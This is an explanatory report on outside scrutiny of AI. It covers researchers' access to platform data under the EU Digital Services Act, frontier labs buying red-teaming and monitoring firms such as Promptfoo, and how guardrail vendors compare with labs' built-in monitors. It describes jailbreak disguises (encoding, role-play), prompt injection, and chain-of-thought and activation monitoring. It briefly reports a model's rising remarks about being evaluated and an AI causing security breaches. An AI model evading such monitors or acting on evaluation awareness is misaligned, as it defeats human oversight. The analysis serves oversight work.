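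Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg two days after the ban that the claim was inaccurate. Facebook had already acknowledged this. The order allowed exceptions for good-faith research, and Levine added that hiding targeted advertising from scrutiny ran counter to the agency's mission.

Facebook had reasons to be careful. A few years earlier, an academic had used an app to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and Facebook later paid the FTC a $5 billion penalty over its privacy practices. But Ad Observer's users had chosen to install it, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the code and concluded that it didn't collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

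Levine's letter took away Facebook's legal excuse but didn't order the company to restore the accounts. The extension kept sending data because, like Datadog's software, it ran on machines that users controlled.

### Twitter's data and X's lawsuit

Academics wrote thousands of papers about Twitter, partly because it gave them free access to its data. It ended that access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers, who reported 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that switched to other platforms. Researchers whose work suffered were probably more likely to respond, so the survey can't show what share of all projects stopped.

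X, formerly Twitter, later cited confidentiality when it refused to give researchers data. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that it was selling equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, and argue that such data can't be too sensitive to share with vetted researchers.

In July 2023 X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had accused it of tolerating hate speech. X claimed that the Center had broken X's terms of service by scraping its site, and had used another organization's login to get data from a commercial monitoring service. X sought tens of millions of dollars in damages, mainly for lost advertising.

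A federal judge in California, Charles Breyer, dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the Center for its speech. X hadn't sued for defamation, which would have raised the question of whether the reports were true. Yet most of the damages it sought were for the reports' effect on advertisers, not for any cost of the scraping. X appealed.

The Center needed eight months and a team of lawyers to win the first round. Most researchers in the Coalition's survey said they feared X would sue them too, so the lawsuit may have discouraged research even though X lost. A lab could likewise use its terms of service to sue someone who tests its models without permission.

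### A legal right to data

The European Union no longer leaves the decision about access entirely to the companies. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) sets stricter rules for platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

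Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(12), they apply to the platform for publicly accessible data. Under Article 40(4), they can request internal data, but a national regulator must first check their independence, security measures and need for the data. Both routes are for research on "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

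The European Commission has enforced the right to public data most forcefully against X. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for failures in giving researchers access. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X had approved only 4.7% of applications for access. The US government has since announced that it will join X's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

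In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to process applications faster, provide data for free and stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape. X has six months to carry out the plan, and an outside audit will follow. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that national regulators, who advise the Commission through a joint board, had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the audit. Bekavac and Palmieri add that X hasn't ruled out blocking scrapers by technical means. They also note that X switched auditors after receiving a critical report in an earlier round of DSA audits. AI developers could do the same under any law that lets them choose their own auditors.

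The Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025. Meta denied breaking the law, and TikTok argued that loosening its safeguards for researchers could conflict with EU privacy law, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

Researchers have had some success in court. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, wanted X's public data to look for coordinated manipulation before Hungary's 2026 election. X argued that an organization couldn't count as a researcher, and that this one was an activist group with inadequate data protection. In February 2026 a Berlin appeal court rejected these arguments and ordered X to provide access without quotas until the end of June. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, who work for the nonprofit and its legal partner, explain that the ruling lets researchers enforce their right to access data themselves, in their home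 courts instead of in Ireland, where most large platforms have their European headquarters. Other German courts don't have to follow the ruling. The nonprofit had lost an earlier case against X because the court thought it had waited too long to sue.

Progress on internal data has been slower. The process opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported the next day, in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that no researcher had yet obtained any data.

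DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team's attempt to get data from TikTok. The team applied on the first day and waited almost four months for an answer. The Irish regulator then rejected the application on five of seven criteria, including proof that the applicants were researchers and were independent of commercial interests. Two team members had taken part in a pilot on how the process should work. A regulator can therefore also be an obstacle, especially for a small group that can't afford help with the paperwork.

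AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, may since have gained vetted access. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported in September that the group was already using such access to study whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. In its own announcement, from the week the process opened, AlgorithmWatch said only that it had requested access.

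### From social networks to AI models

Evaluators of AI have a large advantage over researchers who study social networks because they can produce much of their own data. Any customer can send a released model a question and record the answer, but researchers can't find out what millions of people saw on Instagram that way. Closing its API would also be harder for a lab than closing CrowdTangle was for Meta, because the lab earns its money through the API. But a lab can still suspend a particular evaluator's account, as Facebook did to the researchers in New York. It may have an easy excuse, because someone testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack sends much the same messages as someone planning one.

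Other questions, such as whether a chatbot encourages people's delusions, depend on what happens in ordinary use. Test messages can suggest an answer, but measuring how often it happens requires real conversations, which are far more private than public posts. Labs therefore have a better privacy argument than X had. Boutopoulou recommends three ways to study social networks: scraping, an independent body that would pass on data from platforms, and data donation, in which people volunteer their own records. Donated chat histories could serve AI research in much the same way as Ad Observer, although volunteers may not be typical users.

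None of this helps with training runs, unreleased models or a hidden chain of thought, which no customer can query or donate. Evaluators are worse off here than the people who studied Facebook. Bekavac and Palmieri had their own record of what users saw, so they were able to discover that half the Instagram posts were missing. An evaluator who receives a selection of training logs has nothing similar to compare it with. If OpenAI had left out the rise in o3's remarks about being evaluated, an outsider would have had no obvious way to notice. For this kind of work, evaluators need to be able to search the lab's records themselves, or at least question the staff who made the selection.

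Article 40 will soon apply to part of OpenAI's business. On August 31, 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because its search feature has about 159 million users in the EU. From January 2027 vetted researchers will be able to request OpenAI's internal data for research on systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the company's own duty to assess those risks could extend to the underlying model, including its training data. But the DSA applies to services that already have tens of millions of users, so it doesn't give anyone a right to test a model before release, or to examine one that a lab keeps for its own staff. The slow pace is also a problem. X has until January 2027 to fix researchers' access to its data, almost three years after the DSA took full effect, and a lab may replace its best model several times in that period.

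## What became of the safety tools that were bought?

Some tools from acquired AI testing and monitoring firms have already closed, though the buyers have owned these firms for much less time than Facebook owned CrowdTangle. What happened to each tool seems to have depended mainly on whether the buyer wanted to sell the product or just use it.

The table lists fourteen purchases announced between August 2024 and November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic made four of them, and none of the other buyers trains frontier models. Most of the prices that security companies paid come from Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, which includes some estimates, and several of the dates come from Security Careers Help's *The Great AI Security Gold Rush*.

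| Announced | Company | Buyer | Price | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | about $500 million (estimate) | Cisco built it into its security products |
| Mar. 2025 | Weights & Biases | CoreWeave | $1.7 billion (reported) | Still on sale under its own name |
| Apr. 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million | Its tools became part of Prisma AIRS |
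| Aug. 2025 | Humanloop | Anthropic (team only) | undisclosed | Service closed in September 2025 |
| Sept. 2025 | Statsig | OpenAI | $1.1 billion | Amplitude took the brand and customers in 2026; the team stayed at OpenAI |
| Sept. 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | F5 built its guardrails into its own products |
| Sept. 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | about $300 million | Became the basis of Check Point's AI security center |
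| Nov. 2025 | SPLX | Zscaler | undisclosed | Still on sale |
| Dec. 2025 | Neptune | OpenAI | under $400 million (reported) | Hosted service closed and data deleted in March 2026 |
| Jan. 2026 | Langfuse | ClickHouse | undisclosed | ClickHouse promised to keep it open source |
| Mar. 2026 | Promptfoo | OpenAI | undisclosed | Still open source, with regular releases |
| May 2026 | Deepchecks | Check Point | undisclosed | Check Point took the team and intellectual property |
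| Aug. 2026 | Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | undisclosed | Still on sale |
| Nov. 2026 | Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | undisclosed | Sale not yet complete on November 9 |

Promptfoo is the only one of the labs' four purchases that is strictly a safety tool. Humanloop's software did some of the same work, but companies also used it to develop AI applications generally. Neptune made a tool for training models, and Statsig made one for experimenting with ordinary software. These three purchases are still useful evidence of how a lab treats the outside customers of a company it buys. Among the other ten companies, Weights & Biases and Langfuse make general tools that include evaluation, and most of the rest sell security testing or guardrails. None of the fourteen mainly assessed labs on the public's behalf.

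### Humanloop, Neptune and Statsig

Humanloop helped businesses, including Duolingo, manage the instructions they gave to AI models, test the results and monitor their applications. In August 2025 Anthropic hired Humanloop's three founders and about a dozen engineers without buying its assets, Data Phoenix reported. Humanloop closed its service the next month, so customers had to rebuild their tests elsewhere.

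Anthropic got the people it wanted without having to maintain a product. This kind of deal is also harder for competition authorities to review, because merger rules apply less clearly to hiring people than to buying a company. A lab could hire a nonprofit evaluator's staff in the same way, even though the nonprofit has no shares to sell.

Neptune's software recorded what happened during a model's training so that engineers could compare versions. OpenAI had used the software for more than a year before agreeing to buy Neptune and planned to keep it for itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025).

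Neptune (2025) gave customers of its hosted service three months to leave. It offered refunds for unused time, published guides to moving their records to seven other products, and promised not to give their content to OpenAI. It shut the service down on March 6, 2026 and permanently deleted whatever remained (Neptune, *Service shutdown overview*). Neptune negotiated case by case with customers who ran the software on their own servers, but it also planned to delete the installation files, so those customers had to save copies beforehand.

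Neptune's shutdown was orderly, and customers had alternatives. It still had the effect of foreclosure, because other AI developers that relied on Neptune lost a tool that OpenAI kept. OpenAI may have done this without intending to hurt anyone, simply because it had no interest in running a small software business for other companies, some of them its competitors.

Statsig's customers fared better, at least at first. Companies used its software to test new features on some of their users before releasing them to everyone. OpenAI bought Statsig for $1.1 billion in 2025, then handed its brand and customers to a competitor, Amplitude, in May 2026. The people who built the software stayed at OpenAI, according to MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers*.

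The head of Optimizely, another competitor, told MarTech that Amplitude had bought "a race car without a driver" and would eventually close one of its two overlapping products. The concern is reasonable, though Optimizely wants to win those customers and so isn't a neutral source. It would be more serious for a safety tool, because a guardrail that nobody updates soon misses new attacks, whereas an experimentation tool can go a year without major changes and still work.

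### Promptfoo since the purchase

Promptfoo's software tests AI applications by attacking them, a practice known as red teaming. It sends messages intended to make an application leak data or break its rules, records which ones work, and uses the results to write better attacks. Ian Webster began the project while working at Discord, the chat company, and founded Promptfoo with Michael D'Angelo in 2024.

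By March 2026, Promptfoo had 23 employees and 130,000 monthly users, including teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, according to Webster and D'Angelo in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. In July 2025, only about 30 of the Fortune 500 were using the commercial version, according to Promptfoo figures in The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, so many of the large companies were probably using the free one.

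OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo on March 9. It planned to put Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for building and running agents, and to continue the open-source project. OpenAI didn't disclose the price. The data company PitchBook had valued Promptfoo at about $119 million, according to CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*, while Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* put its July 2025 valuation at $86 million. The deal seems to have closed by March 16, when Promptfoo announced on its code page that it had joined OpenAI.

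The founders promised to keep the software open source, support models from many companies, and continue serving customers. Eight months later, OpenAI had kept the first two promises. The code was still under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The latest release came out on October 25, and developers were still changing the code on November 9, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026).

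Cankurt (2026) reported in *Promptfoo* in November that the software also still worked with models from Anthropic and Google. One release added support for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic launched in April, so Promptfoo's developers must have done that work under OpenAI's ownership. It is less clear whether rival labs still use the software themselves. After the purchase, Promptfoo advertised that both OpenAI and Anthropic used it, but this was its own claim and may have been out of date.

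In June OpenAI began winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended that customers move to Promptfoo. OpenAI explained that Evals kept tests and results on OpenAI's platform, whereas Promptfoo keeps them in a file that customers can store with their own code and run on their own computers. The move gave customers more control over their tests, but they had to recreate them by hand. A company that had chosen Evals because a lab's own tool seemed safer had to switch anyway, much as Neptune's customers did.

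### How far an open-source promise goes

Promptfoo released its code under the MIT license, so if OpenAI closed the project, anyone could fork the last open version, as Amazon did with Elasticsearch. But the fork wouldn't come with the developers who keep the attacks up to date, and it might not include the specialized models that Promptfoo's commercial platform uses to write them. Volunteers might also struggle to maintain a fork for years, which Amazon could afford to do.

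The founders' promises had no end date, and OpenAI alone decides whether to keep them. OpenAI could make the promises more credible by transferring the project to a nonprofit foundation, as Amazon eventually did with OpenSearch.

Even an open tool that works with every model can give its owner an advantage. Suppose the furniture retailer uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, and the tool finds 12 successful attacks on the first and 20 on the second. If OpenAI's engineers saw the new attacks a month before everyone else, they may have fixed some weaknesses that Anthropic didn't yet know about. The comparison would then make OpenAI's model look safer than it is, even though nobody had rigged the test. The retailer could check the result with a second tool, such as garak, from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

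Anyone can read the code to see which attacks Promptfoo includes, but missing attacks are harder to notice. Outsiders can help expose these gaps by submitting attacks that work on OpenAI's models, because the project's developers would have to accept or reject them in public. The Next Web reported more than 248 contributors in March, and Cankurt reported 394 in November. That suggests outsiders are still taking part, though some of the new contributors may work for OpenAI and the two counts may not be comparable.

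Commercial customers have another reason to be careful, because their test results can show how a rival lab's model fails in a real business, which would be valuable to OpenAI. Neptune promised that its customers' content wouldn't go to OpenAI, but Webster and D'Angelo made no such promise in their announcement. Customers' contracts may well forbid this sharing, but a bank that uses Promptfoo to test Claude should check that its own contract does.

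### Goodfire and Trail of Bits

Labs don't always buy the safety companies they show interest in. Goodfire develops ways to examine a model's internal workings and find out why it behaves as it does. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. But in November Goodfire was still a separate company, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside assessors.

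Five billion dollars is about 40 times PitchBook's valuation of Promptfoo, so staying independent may have cost Goodfire's owners a lot of money. But independence could make commercial sense, because Goodfire's work requires deep access to a model, and Anthropic or Google would be unlikely to give that to an OpenAI subsidiary. If Goodfire can sell to every lab, it may eventually be worth more than any one of them would pay for it. Few safety companies could count on that, and most have investors who would find it hard to turn down a much smaller offer.

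Goodfire also has ties to a lab. Anthropic took part in its $50 million funding round in April 2025, so one of OpenAI's main competitors owns part of a company that examines OpenAI's models. Most rules on evaluators' independence address a lab's influence over reports about itself. When a rival holds the stake, the evaluator might be too harsh or information might leak. OpenAI has good reason to ask what Anthropic can learn from its stake, even though a minority stake doesn't give Anthropic control of Goodfire.

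OpenAI has also held early talks about buying Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes security flaws in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. Early talks often end without a deal, so they don't count as a purchase here. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a program the two companies already worked on together, which helps volunteers repair widely used software.

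OpenAI used Neptune before buying it, and Promptfoo had listed OpenAI as a user. A small company that works with a lab gains income and a famous customer, but the lab also learns whether the company is worth buying, much as Amazon learned what to stock from outside sellers' results.

### Buyers that don't train frontier models

Security companies have bought many more safety tools than the labs have. Forrester lists eight purchases over 18 months, totaling about $2.5 billion. It expects the buyers to build the start-ups' tools into the firewalls and other security products that large companies already use.

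At least some buyers built the tools into their own products. Palo Alto Networks put Protect AI's red teaming and monitoring tools into Prisma AIRS, and F5 added CalypsoAI's guardrails to its software for delivering applications, according to *Agentic AI Security*, by the newsletter writer kenhuangus. Cisco launched a product based on Robust Intelligence's technology in January 2025. Check Point planned to make Lakera the center of its AI security research, SecurityWeek reported. Cankurt was still recommending Lakera's guardrail by name more than a year after Check Point announced the purchase.

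A guardrail from Check Point is still independent of the lab that made the furniture retailer's model. Check Point has a commercial reason to support every popular model, because its customers use several of them. But the retailer now depends on Check Point. It might have to buy a larger package to get the guardrail, and the guardrail would be harder to replace once it was part of the retailer's firewall. Forrester advises customers to ask whether vendors will sell AI security separately.

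Many of the buyers, however, do business with the labs. Cisco invested in Anthropic in March 2025, seven months after announcing its purchase of Robust Intelligence. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also among the first partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. A security company that could lose early access to the strongest models has a reason not to embarrass the lab that provides them. None of this shows that any of the three has softened a test or withheld a finding, but a small start-up with no such partnership would have had less to lose by publishing an unfavorable finding.

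The conflict is more direct at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. It bought Weights & Biases, whose software records training runs, as Neptune's did, and also helps companies evaluate their AI applications. By September 2025 OpenAI had agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion for computing power. Neptune helped its customers move to Weights & Biases, among other products, so some of them left a tool that OpenAI was buying for one owned by a major OpenAI supplier.

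Langfuse seems to have fewer conflicts of interest. Its open-source software records and scores what AI applications do, and it already stored those records in ClickHouse's database before ClickHouse bought it. ClickHouse earns money when companies store more records, whichever lab's model produced them. It could still favor its own database over a competitor's, but that wouldn't distort what customers learn about a model's safety.

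An owner that doesn't train frontier models will usually keep a safety tool working with several labs' models and have no reason to hide the faults of any one of them, which is what matters most to companies that use AI. It is less clear that such an owner would pay for research that mainly benefits the public, since its customers mostly want to stop attacks on their own businesses.

### Counting the outcomes

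Frontier labs bought four tools. Two closed to outside customers, one went to another company without its developers, and one, Promptfoo, is still available from its buyer, OpenAI. Promptfoo is also the only one of the four that is strictly a safety tool, and the one that fits most closely with an OpenAI product. Buyers other than the labs have mostly kept selling what they bought, often as part of a larger product, though it isn't clear what happened to Deepchecks's customers.

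Four cases are too few to establish that a tool has a 50% chance of closing if a lab buys it. Even if they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 7% to 93%, and they are far from random, since three involve the same buyer and all four are well known. The comparison with other buyers is also misleading, because security companies sell security products and would probably keep one they had just bought. A lab that wanted to build a large security business might do the same.

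The table leaves out many other deals, including SentinelOne's purchase of Prompt Security and Snyk's purchase of Invariant Labs. SecurityWeek tracked 426 cybersecurity deals in 2025, 13 of them involving AI companies. The table also omits start-ups that closed because nobody wanted to buy them. It can't show how the more recent purchases will turn out, since even CrowdTangle would have counted as a success eight months after it was bought.

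A list of companies drawn up before their outcomes were known is better evidence. *The AI Agent Security Acquisition Wave*, a blog post on the market, revisits a list of start-ups to watch from the summer of 2025 and reports that most had since sold or agreed to sell. This is only one person's list, and a writer looking for promising companies will tend to pick those that buyers also want. Still, it suggests that independence is often temporary even for the more successful vendors.

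In November 2026 Agent Security Index compared six commercial red teaming platforms. Three were independent, and companies outside the frontier labs had bought or agreed to buy the other three. It also compared ten open-source tools. Four of the five most bookmarked on the code-sharing site GitHub came from companies that develop their own AI models: OpenAI, NVIDIA, Tencent and Microsoft. Only OpenAI got its tool by buying a start-up, so a count of purchases misses much of the testing software that model developers now supply.

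## Can guardrail and monitoring vendors compete with tools built into the model platform?

Vendors that are still independent have to compete with labs and clouds that include similar tools with their models. How well they can compete depends a good deal on where their tool sits. Suppose a customer asks the furniture retailer's agent for a refund. The message goes from the website to the lab's model, which works out what to do in its chain of thought and requests a refund of $180. The agent's software carries out the request, and a log records the exchange. A vendor could put a tool at any of these points, but it would need the lab's help at some of them.

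### Where a tool can sit

A *gateway* relays messages between the retailer's application and the model. It needs only those messages, which the retailer already has. LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation*, part of the documentation for one such gateway, shows how to run OpenAI's content filter alongside Presidio, a tool that finds personal data. The lab can check the same text, and may be able to compare it with the account's earlier conversations. But the lab doesn't have the retailer's order database, so it can't check whether the customer bought the sofa. A gateway is less useful if the agent runs on the lab's servers, because the agent's intermediate steps don't pass through the gateway.

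A *hook* is a point in the agent's software where another program can inspect an action before it happens. Filters that only classify text aren't well suited to inspecting actions. The paper *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of "rm -rf /", a command to delete everything on a computer. Llama Guard, Meta's text filter, classifies the command partly by the words around it, though the deletion is irreversible whatever those words are. Newer tools check the actions themselves. ShieldAgent, one of several that *guardscope* (2026) describes, extracts rules from a company's policy documents and checks the agent's actions against them.

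Whoever writes an agent's software decides where to put the hooks, the points where other code can be attached. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents, provide hooks but no safety rules of their own, so vendors can supply the rules. In a lab's own agent, the lab controls the hooks and can supply the checks too. OpenAI, for example, runs agents in a sandbox that limits what they can reach and uses an automatic reviewer that can reject an action.

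A *log reader* works from records of what the agent did. If the agent runs on the retailer's systems, the retailer owns these records and can give a vendor logs from several labs' models. *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents* (Orbach, 2026) describes Dante Security, a start-up that connects agents' actions to the employees responsible for them. A lab often wouldn't know who those employees were. A log reader's main disadvantage is that the refund may have gone out before the tool reads the log.

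A *chain-of-thought reader* looks for warning signs in the model's reasoning, such as a decision to approve a doubtful refund because checking it would take too long. The lab controls this text. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were giving most API customers summaries of their newest models' reasoning instead of the full text. A summary may omit the suspicious sentence that a vendor's tool needs to catch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a first-party monitor that checks both the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

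An *activation reader* examines the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run at every token during internal training and testing and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, the actions and the full sequence of events. Customers don't get activations from a closed model. With Astra they don't even get log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, these are unavailable whenever a model reasons before answering, and Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off.

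None of these limits applies to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If the retailer ran one on its own servers, it could give a vendor the model's full reasoning and activations. A vendor could also monitor an agent from beneath its software. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI* (Bosch, 2026) describes a design that combines software containment with independent monitoring in hardware. A lab couldn't remove such a monitor from a customer's own machines, but the monitor would have no access to a model running in the lab's data center.

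### What the labs and clouds already supply

The table lists some of the main products. A lab's filter can often check output from a rival's model because it needs only the text.

| Company | Product | Price | Covers rivals' models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Moderation API, a content filter | Free, with rate limits | Yes |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies a customer's own policy | Free to download | Yes |
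| OpenAI | Misalignment monitoring | Built into GPT-6 Astra | No |
| OpenAI | Frontier, a platform for managing agents | Undisclosed at launch | Yes, other vendors' agents |
| Anthropic | Constitutional Classifiers | Not sold separately | No |
| Google | Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens above a free allowance | Yes |
| Microsoft | Azure Content Safety | By usage | Yes |
| Amazon | Bedrock Guardrails | By usage | Yes |

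The filters built into model platforms are cheap, so a vendor whose product does only the same job can't charge much more. OpenAI doesn't count use of its Moderation API toward customers' normal quotas, according to *OpenAI Moderation*, a Mozilla.ai guide. OpenAI also offers a free code library for building guardrails, but warns that the library calls its paid APIs. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consulting firm Wavestone, found Google's Model Armor the cheapest of the three cloud filters. In December 2024 Amazon cut the price of its main content filter by 80%, to $0.15 per 1,000 blocks of up to 1,000 characters. That is about $0.60 per million tokens, assuming four characters per token.

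Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell other companies' models on their clouds. Amazon's filter is a first-party tool when it checks Amazon's own model, but not when it checks Anthropic's Claude. Even then, it isn't fully independent, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Google has also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring is harder for an outsider to match. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the monitoring covers all external use of Astra with tools and uses significant computing power. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if the retailer's agent uses the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

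The monitor also works asynchronously, checking the agent's activity without holding up every step, so it could stop an agent soon after a harmful action instead of before it. A hook that holds every refund above $200 would still be useful. So would a tool that checks refunds against the retailer's policy, because OpenAI's monitor looks for unauthorized behavior and wouldn't necessarily detect what this retailer considers a bad refund.

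OpenAI's Frontier platform takes away some of the advantage that vendors get from multi-homing. At Frontier's launch, VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches centralized agent platform* reported that OpenAI hadn't made clear whether the platform would accept other companies' models. But DeepLearning.AI's *Management for Agents* reported that it could manage agents whatever model they used, and OpenAI now advertises monitoring and logs for third-party agents. When Frontier monitors an agent based on Claude, though, Anthropic is unlikely to give OpenAI the model's activations, so OpenAI has to rely on data that a start-up can also get from the customer.

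### How well the filters work

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) provides the most useful comparison, with tests of 33 systems from 17 developers. The UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant, and none of the researchers works for a guardrail vendor. They compared specialized filters with general models asked to judge each message. For content moderation, they used 1,400 requests, 1,100 of them harmful. They also disguised harmful and harmless requests as jailbreaks, messages designed to get around a model's safety training, for example by encoding the words or putting the request inside a role-play. They used public datasets to test for prompt injection, the hidden instructions that worry the retailer.

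| Task | System | Attacks or harmful requests caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's open-weight filter | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight general model | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Jailbreaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
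| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |

Specialized filters did as well as general models on content moderation and were about five times faster. But the best specialized filter was Alibaba's, which anyone can download, so an independent vendor would struggle to sell a plain content filter that is only as good.

The two specialized tools were clearly better than the general models at detecting prompt injection, and no general model caught more than 69.2% of the attacks. But Waibl and colleagues had asked the general models to look for harmful content, not injected instructions, so asking about injections might narrow the gap. False alarms also matter. If the retailer received 10,000 harmless messages a day and the test's rates held, PIGuard would flag 30 of them and Lakera Guard 1,440.

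Lakera Guard's 81.9% false alarm rate on jailbreaks is partly due to how the test defines a mistake. Waibl and colleagues labeled harmless requests as harmless even when they were disguised as jailbreaks, so blocking one counted as a false alarm. A retailer might be happy to block a question about sofa cushions wrapped in an elaborate role-play about a power station, but a company that runs a general chatbot probably wouldn't be.

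Specialized products had done worse in an earlier test. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five of them with general models. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful requests, whether plain or disguised, and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Lakera Guard caught 66.5% of the plain requests and 77.8% of the disguised ones, and flagged 10.1% of the harmless ones. (The paper's summary table seems to swap Lakera's two detection rates, since Lakera's results by category average 66.5% for plain requests.) Neither ranking has lasted long, so neither vendors nor labs can count on keeping a technical lead.

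The same test gave a good reason to use some kind of separate filter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it correctly classified as harmful when asked. A separate check of each message could therefore have stopped many bad answers, even if the same model did the checking.

Tests of the cloud providers' own filters are less reliable. Wavestone used Promptfoo to attack applications protected by Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's filters. Even at their lowest settings, Amazon's and Google's filters did better than Microsoft's. Higher settings blocked more attacks but also more harmless messages. A leaderboard from the vendor GuardionAI, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, ranks Microsoft's filter ahead of the other two, but it also ranks GuardionAI's own product first.

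| Filter | Attacks missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI's ModernGuard | 15.4% | 16.3% |
| Microsoft's Prompt Shield | 72.1% | 2.4% |
| Google's Model Armor | 89.3% | 4.7% |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | 94.3% | 0.3% |

GuardionAI's product caught far more attacks than Amazon's, but it flagged about 50 times as many harmless messages. Some of the difference may come from sensitivity settings, so one result per product doesn't show which is best. A fairer test would set every filter to the same false-alarm rate and then count missed attacks.

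Several other comparisons come from companies that sell one of the products they test. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) at Enkrypt AI compared the company's guardrail with filters from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Guardrails AI, and found that stronger security often made a system less usable. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* states that its aim is to validate the effectiveness of DKnownAI's product. Guardrails AI publishes an index of 24 systems, and Waibl and colleagues note that its own products lead most of the categories. These results could all be correct, but a buyer should give them less weight than tests by organizations that sell none of the products.

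Even a neutral researcher can favor one supplier by accident. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system. The researchers had used another Mistral model to write some of the harmful requests, and suspected that the small model was better at detecting requests written in a related model's style. After a different model paraphrased those requests, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

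These tests don't settle whether built-in tools are better. BELLS-O left out conversations with several turns, agents and real customer traffic, and Anthropic's classifiers weren't available for outsiders to test on their own. A filter may also be less necessary if the model itself resists most attacks. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. If that held in practice, about one-eighteenth as many attacks would get through, and a vendor's injection filter would have much less to catch. Customers with cheaper models would still have more use for one.

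### How a lab can make a vendor's work harder

A lab can include a monitor in the price of its model, much as Microsoft bundles Defender with its other software. It may also be able to run the monitor for less than a vendor could. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a lab charges $100 for inference that costs it $50, a monitor that needs 20% as much inference costs the lab $10, but a vendor paying the normal price spends $20. The vendor could reduce this cost with a small open-weight model, which BELLS-O suggests is good enough for some of the work.

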